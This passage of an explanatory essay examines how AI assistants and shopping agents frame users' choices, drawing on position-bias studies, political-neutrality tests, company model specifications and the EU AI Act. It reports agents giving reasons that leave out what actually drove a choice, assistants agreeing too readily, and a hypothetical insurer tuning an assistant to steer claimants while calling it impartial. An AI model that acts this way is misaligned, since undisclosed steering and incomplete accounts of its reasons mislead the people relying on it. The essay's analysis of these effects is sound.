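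If that is right, a warning might help by encouraging people to argue. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found, in two studies with 3,208 people, that a short, general warning gave some protection. Warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments, perhaps because people can argue with a claim made in conversation, but have no one to argue with once a suggested phrase is part of their own sentence.

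### Which options an agent picks

Some assistants also act for the user, for example by buying things. A shopping agent chooses a product from a page, so it influences the outcome even more directly than a lawyer who gives a client a list of options. The user may never see the alternatives.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to study how agents choose. It showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or fitness watches, in two rows of four. The researchers told each model to pick a good one for a typical person, and randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings and labels across hundreds of trials per product category. Any consistent preference for a place on the page therefore had to come from the place itself.

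They fitted a standard choice model, in which each feature of a product adds to or subtracts from its score. The chance of picking a product is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of that quantity for all eight products. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to the score. Since e^1.224 is about 3.4, Claude was about 3.4 times as likely to pick a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it.

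The published estimates can be used to calculate each position's chance of being chosen if all eight products were identical. Without a position effect, that chance would be 12.5 percent.

| Model | Best place on the page | Chance | Worst place on the page | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
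| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

All three models favored the top row but disagreed about the columns. Telling the models to ignore position did not substantially reduce the effect. It also persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of product data, so screen layout was not the cause. Human shoppers also favor the top of a page, but a careful person can scroll down.

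Besides position, badges and labels also affected which products the agents chose. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10 percent to 24.3 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9 percent with GPT-4.1 and 42.6 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it slightly. The researchers had assigned these badges at random, though it is reasonable to treat a shop's endorsement as evidence of quality. The agents also made plain mistakes. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 percent of the time.

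The agents were otherwise fairly sensible, preferring lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews. Each agent was instructed to explain its choice by its main criteria, so a shopper would see those reasons. But an explanation based on price and ratings can be true and still leave out that the product was in the top row.

For some products, the models also concentrated their choices so heavily that certain brands never sold, including Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers. Product preferences varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25 percent of the time. A shopper who uses only one agent would not know that another would have bought something else.

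Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. The change made no significant difference in three-quarters of the tests, but in the rest the difference was large, up to 23.6 percentage points for a phone cover. *AI–AI bias* reports that models choosing between pairs of products or films tended to favor the ones with AI-written descriptions, though less strongly for films. If this preference holds in real shops, sellers who write their own descriptions would lose customers for a reason unrelated to their products.

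All of these findings about agents come from model outputs. No customers bought anything, and nobody checked whether people would be unhappy with the agents' choices. The tests also gave the agents no user preferences. When a user asks for the cheapest option, agents pay more attention to price, though an option's position still has some effect. There is even less evidence on how the options in an assistant's list affect human readers. What an assistant omits is the hardest to study, because readers can't react to it.

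The figures for particular models will soon be out of date. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row, and each product's share of purchases changed substantially. A shopper who had learned to correct for the old bias would have been correcting in the wrong direction after the update.

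## What should AI systems do if every answer frames a choice?

An AI assistant brings much the same habits to everyone who uses it. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, it changed the model's shopping habits for everybody at once. A lawyer who always mentions the drawbacks of a trial last affects only his own clients, and another lawyer may have the opposite habit.

### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose the way each adviser lays out the choice changes how many clients in every hundred settle, and call that change the adviser's tilt. Some tilts are toward settling and others toward suing. They average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of advisers have a tilt of 5 points or less in either direction.

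If the tilts are independent, the standard deviation of their average is 5 divided by the square root of the number of advisers. For 10,000 advisers that is 5/100, or 0.05 points, so the individual tilts almost completely cancel out.

Real lawyers' tilts are correlated, since lawyers read the same textbooks, and most of Dinerstein's students brought Mr. Fisher the same three alternatives. If the tilts of any two advisers have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over N advisers is 5² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N). With ρ at 0.1 and many advisers, the standard deviation of the average is about 1.6 points, and adding more advisers hardly lowers it. If everyone consults a single system, the standard deviation stays at 5 points.

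OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If one in a thousand of them asks for help each week with a decision like the injured woman's, that is 1.2 million decisions a week.

| Who gives the advice | Standard deviation of the average tilt | Net decisions a tilt of that size moves each week |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent advisers | 0.05 points | 600 |
| 10,000 advisers, correlation 0.1 | 1.6 points | 19,000 |
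| Three AI systems with independent tilts | 2.9 points | 35,000 |
| One AI system | 5 points | 60,000 |

The 5-point tilt is a made-up figure, and probably too high for an assistant. The unsteered models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested had no detectable effect on opinions. With a 1-point tilt, the last row falls to 12,000.

The calculation also assumes that advisers have equal numbers of clients and no bias in common. If fees reward every lawyer for settling quickly, averaging doesn't remove that bias. The calculation further assumes that the assistant tilts the same way for everyone, which is doubtful because its wording changes from one conversation to the next.

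The table shows net effects, which makes human advisers look better than they are for the individual client. An adviser with a typical tilt changes about four decisions in a hundred, even if another adviser's tilt cancels the effect in the total. A biased assistant's advice is no worse for the woman with the injured back than that of a randomly chosen biased lawyer. But if the same assistant nudged most claimants toward settling, insurers could learn to make lower offers, and she could not escape the tilt by asking a friend who uses the same assistant.

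Scale also makes the tilt easier to detect. To find a 5-point difference between two ways of ordering the options, a researcher needs about 1,600 people for each order. A lawyer with 200 such clients a year would need sixteen years to reach that total, while an AI system handling 1.2 million decisions a week would need less than half an hour. The company would still have to learn what users chose, which it usually cannot see, and it would be experimenting on people who came for help. Even so, a developer has a much weaker excuse than a lawyer for never measuring the effect.

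### Withholding opinions

Ellmann charged that neutral lawyers withhold useful opinions, cannot avoid framing choices, leave out moral and political questions, and impose one rational method of deciding. Keeping an assistant's opinions out of its answers addresses none of these charges, and withholding useful opinions is the first thing he criticized. The argument for doing it anyway is that an assistant talks with far more people than a lawyer does, so its opinions could influence many more.

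Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 describing how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. It argues that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Claude should therefore be as reticent as most professionals about its own opinions on hot-button political questions, though it can set out the arguments. Anthropic also wants Claude to protect people's ability to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. On other questions, it wants Claude to be candid, and it criticizes vague answers meant to avoid controversy.

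OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganized it around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when asked to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

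Giving an opinion only when the user asks is close to what Binder and Price allowed for independent clients in 1977, except that the model doesn't first have to decide whether the user is independent. It shares the weakness Dinerstein saw in their version, since people who don't know they can ask won't hear an opinion.

Neither company's rule stops the assistant from giving its view on the $40,000 offer, and that seems right. That view may rest on facts the user has never heard of, such as how rarely juries award the full amount. A model's view on abortion, by contrast, would give her little new information, and repeating it to a billion people could do real damage.

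Silence can also steer users. In an earlier revision of its Model Spec, from February 2025, OpenAI told its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, and it listed selective emphasis and refusing to discuss controversial subjects as ways of doing so. This is close to Ellmann's critique. But the rule doesn't cover an assistant that happens to list settlement first, because that assistant has no agenda.

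### Surfacing considerations

OpenAI writes in its new Model Spec that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Instead, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. It can raise these points rather than keep quiet, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision already made.

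OpenAI's example, a user who might later regret sending an angry email, is fairly easy. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. In Mr. Gaynor's case, which was hard, his lawyers also raised overlooked consequences and helped him reflect, but almost entirely when he wanted to stay. OpenAI's rule would stop a model from signing the settlement for him, but not from reserving "have you considered...?" for the answers it rated unwise.

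Moral questions get less room. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the reorganization, gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer starts on the plan, while the one that violates the Spec begins with ethical questions for the user to consider.

Ellmann and Cochran would recognize a tobacco plan that leaves out smokers as similar to a lawyer's advice that lists every consequence for the client and none for anyone else. OpenAI argues that if its models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be adjudicating morality very broadly. That is a good reason not to refuse the tobacco plan, but a weaker reason to leave smokers out of it, because the omission also affects every user. An assistant could include effects on other people in the plan's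 list of risks without first making the user justify the request.

### Balanced answers, and tests for balance

If an assistant can't avoid influencing people, perhaps it can at least do so evenly. Political scientists usually call this neutrality, which is harder to define than it looks. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, points out that a model trained to have no effect on people's beliefs would lie to stop them from changing their minds. Accuracy is not enough either, because someone can deceive with true facts alone.

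Stray proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. The best answer on a controversial topic is the one that the most people on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, provided the same percentage approves on both sides. Suppose 80 percent of one side and 60 percent of the other approve of one answer, 55 percent of each side approve of a second, and 70 percent of each side approve of a third. The third best meets the standard, because approval of the first is uneven and fewer people approve of the second.

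This approach has the major advantage that it could be measured, but it needs a question with identifiable sides. In the settlement example, a developer might ask people who settled similar claims and people who went to trial whether an answer fairly represents their reasons. That would probably reveal a missing consideration, but it might not reveal an order effect, because readers can approve of an answer without noticing how it influenced them. The writers Röttger and colleagues studied even preferred AI-assisted text after objecting to how it distorted them.

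Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no system can fully meet such a standard, since people disagree about what a neutral answer would be and developers make choices at every stage of building a model. They still think the effort is worthwhile, whereas Simon concluded that it was pointless for lawyers. They take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and list ways to approximate it, such as presenting several reasonable viewpoints and disclosing a system's leanings. Dinerstein made the same reply to Simon in 1990.

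One proposal is to have many AI systems with different biases, so that no single one dominates. The arithmetic above supports this only if the biases are independent. When researchers recently compared models' political answers, all the models leaned the same way, so adding another like them would cancel little of the bias.

The two largest developers of these tests have mostly looked at politics. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with different political slants. Another model scored the answers for five faults, such as presenting the model's own political opinion, covering one side more fully, or escalating a user's anger. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower on bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. The second figure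 is low partly because most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics.

Anthropic published a test the following month that uses pairs of requests, for example one for an essay in favor of a policy and one for an essay against it. A model passes if it helps equally well with both. With 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, the scores for even-handedness were:

| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
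| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

All of these models are now old, and the grader was itself a Claude model, which may react to differences in wording that people don't notice.

Pairs of liberal and conservative requests expose one kind of bias well, because a model that writes a strong essay for one side and a weak one for the other fails regardless of which side is right. But a model can pass by writing two equally one-sided answers. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing arguments in 46 percent of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28 percent, although both scored well on even-handedness. The pairs also would not reveal that an assistant always describes lawsuits as ordeals.

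Balance therefore answers part of Ellmann's charge about framing, and part of the charge about missing questions if the developers think to include them. But it also adds an influence of its own, because five points on each side suggest an even choice, even when one point matters more than all five on the other side.

### A recommendation with reasons

Ellmann's own remedy was to offer the opinion. When the woman asks what to do, the assistant tells her that a trial is worth $60,000 on average against an offer of $40,000, so in her place it would sue, unless she needs the money within two years or could not bear to end up with nothing. She then knows which option the assistant favors and which circumstances would change its advice.

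An AI system that makes a mistake repeats it with every user who asks a similar question. A defense lawyer who wrongly recommends guilty pleas misleads a few hundred clients in a career. Human advisers also make more varied mistakes, so a second lawyer may well correct the first.

Another fault models share with lawyers is agreeing too readily. If the woman mentions that she hates courtrooms, an agreeable assistant may recommend the settlement and cite that as the reason. Constantin reports that under the new Spec the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

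Reasons help only if they are the ones that produced the recommendation. A shopping agent that explains its choice by price and ratings may have picked the product because of its position on the page. According to Anthropic's constitution, if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This is a useful check on deliberate influence, but a model can't disclose a position effect it has no way of noticing. The developer could disclose it by publishing measurements of the effect.

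So open recommendations answer the objection about withheld opinions but not the one about framing. They make most sense when the user can check the reasons and the choice mostly affects her.

### Asking about goals first

Dinerstein wanted lawyers and clients to discuss goals before looking at any list of options, and the main objection was cost. An AI assistant removes most of that cost. It can ask the woman what she hopes to get from the claim, hear about the apology and the cousin, and only then mention mediation, in a few minutes and without a fee.

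This response addresses more of Ellmann's list than the others here. It reduces the influence of the options the assistant presents. Asking who else the decision affects can raise moral questions without a lecture. The assistant can also ask how the user likes to make decisions, so that it relies less on a single method, though someone who wanted to go by instinct may not enjoy the questions.

But questions also frame choices. Asking "How soon do you need the money?" treats speed as a goal before she has said it is one. A user who wanted a quick answer may also give up, or type anything to get past the questions, and the assistant will then base its answer on a careless reply.

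Assistants can skip the questions by using what they remember from earlier conversations, which a new lawyer can't do. If the woman complained about an overdue bill in March, the assistant might put the certain money first in June without her knowing why. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes OpenAI's new rules for using such memories. The model should not turn a request made in one setting into a lasting preference, and it should keep what the user said apart from what it inferred. Preferences it infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization, and if they ask how the model used their history, it should answer fully and accurately.

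Those rules are good for somebody who thinks to ask, but in practice the assistant would help more by saying, before listing anything, that it was assuming she needed money soon.

### Varying the order

An assistant can list settlement first for half its users and trial first for the rest. If being listed first raises an option's share by 5 percentage points, then of the 1.2 million people in the earlier example, 600,000 see settlement first and 30,000 of them settle because of the order. Another 30,000 sue because they saw trial first. The two effects cancel in the totals, but the order still changes what 60,000 people choose.

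Random order therefore removes the harm that scale adds, but not the harm to the individual. She would be better off seeing both orders, or asking twice in fresh conversations to find out whether the answer, or her reaction to it, changes. Many people would be unsettled by getting a different presentation each time, but Mrs. Jones would have learned something from it.

Shuffling works better for agents that buy things. The agent can look at the same eight staplers in several random orders and buy the one it picks most often, so that the top row no longer determines the purchase and the shopper doesn't have to read the reordered lists. Shuffling doesn't remove the agent's brand preferences, though, or account for products the shop never showed it.

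Order is also easier to randomize than wording or the set of options. A program can shuffle a list, but it can vary whether an offer is called "guaranteed money" or "a partial payment" only if someone writes both versions, and it can't include an option that nobody thought of.

### Letting users set the rules

OpenAI treats most of its rules as defaults. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) said it preferred to put as many instructions as possible at the weakest level, where context alone can override them, to avoid being paternalistic. In its March 2026 account, OpenAI explains that users can set tone, depth and even point of view, but that only an explicit instruction can override the defaults for truthfulness and objectivity, so that these defaults do not drift unnoticed.

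A user could therefore tell her assistant to give its opinion first, argue against whatever she proposes, or skip the pros and cons. This addresses Ellmann's objections to withholding opinions and to using a single method more directly than anything a lawyer's office offers, and it respects people who want to decide in their own way.

Most people will never change the settings, so the company that writes the defaults is still choosing for most of its users. Those who do change them may mainly ask for agreement, which makes the assistant more pleasant without giving them more freedom.

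Developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, can also change the settings, and their interests may conflict with the user's. Under the 2025 text, they could override user-level defaults, and OpenAI noted that users may not know about a developer's instructions or share the developer's goals. The woman, for example, might be chatting with an assistant on the insurer's own website. For its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to "intentionally compromise objectivity". The Spec's overall ban on using OpenAI's models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy also applies to developers, and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left it unchanged. Neither commitment covers unintended bias, and Mowshowitz and Constantin both describe the Spec as still largely a set of defaults that can be overridden. OpenAI also concedes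 that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

Law could require what the companies now promise. The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2, 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Article 5 applies when all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
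- The objective or the effect is to distort someone's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
- The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Because the second condition includes effects, a company can break the law without meaning to distort anyone's decision. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban also recognize that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without its developer intending it. So Article 5 is broader than definitions of manipulation that require a purpose, such as Faden and Beauchamp's.

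An ordinary unintended tilt still almost certainly falls outside it. An assistant that lists settlement first meets the third condition if the woman would otherwise have sued. But the list is in plain view, which makes it hard to call subliminal, and nobody designed the order to manipulate her. Her ability to decide is probably not "appreciably" impaired, and it would be hard to show that taking $40,000 instead of gambling on $100,000 is a significant harm. She would also have to prove what she would have chosen after reading a different answer. A regulator with the developer's experiments could show that for users as a group, but not for her.

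The case changes if the developer knows how the order of options affects people. Suppose an insurer tests its assistant with the options in two orders, finds that putting settlement first saves money, and keeps that order for that reason while telling claimants that the assistant is impartial. An innocent developer might have shipped the same order, but this insurer chose it for its effect and lied about it, so the words "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" begin to fit.
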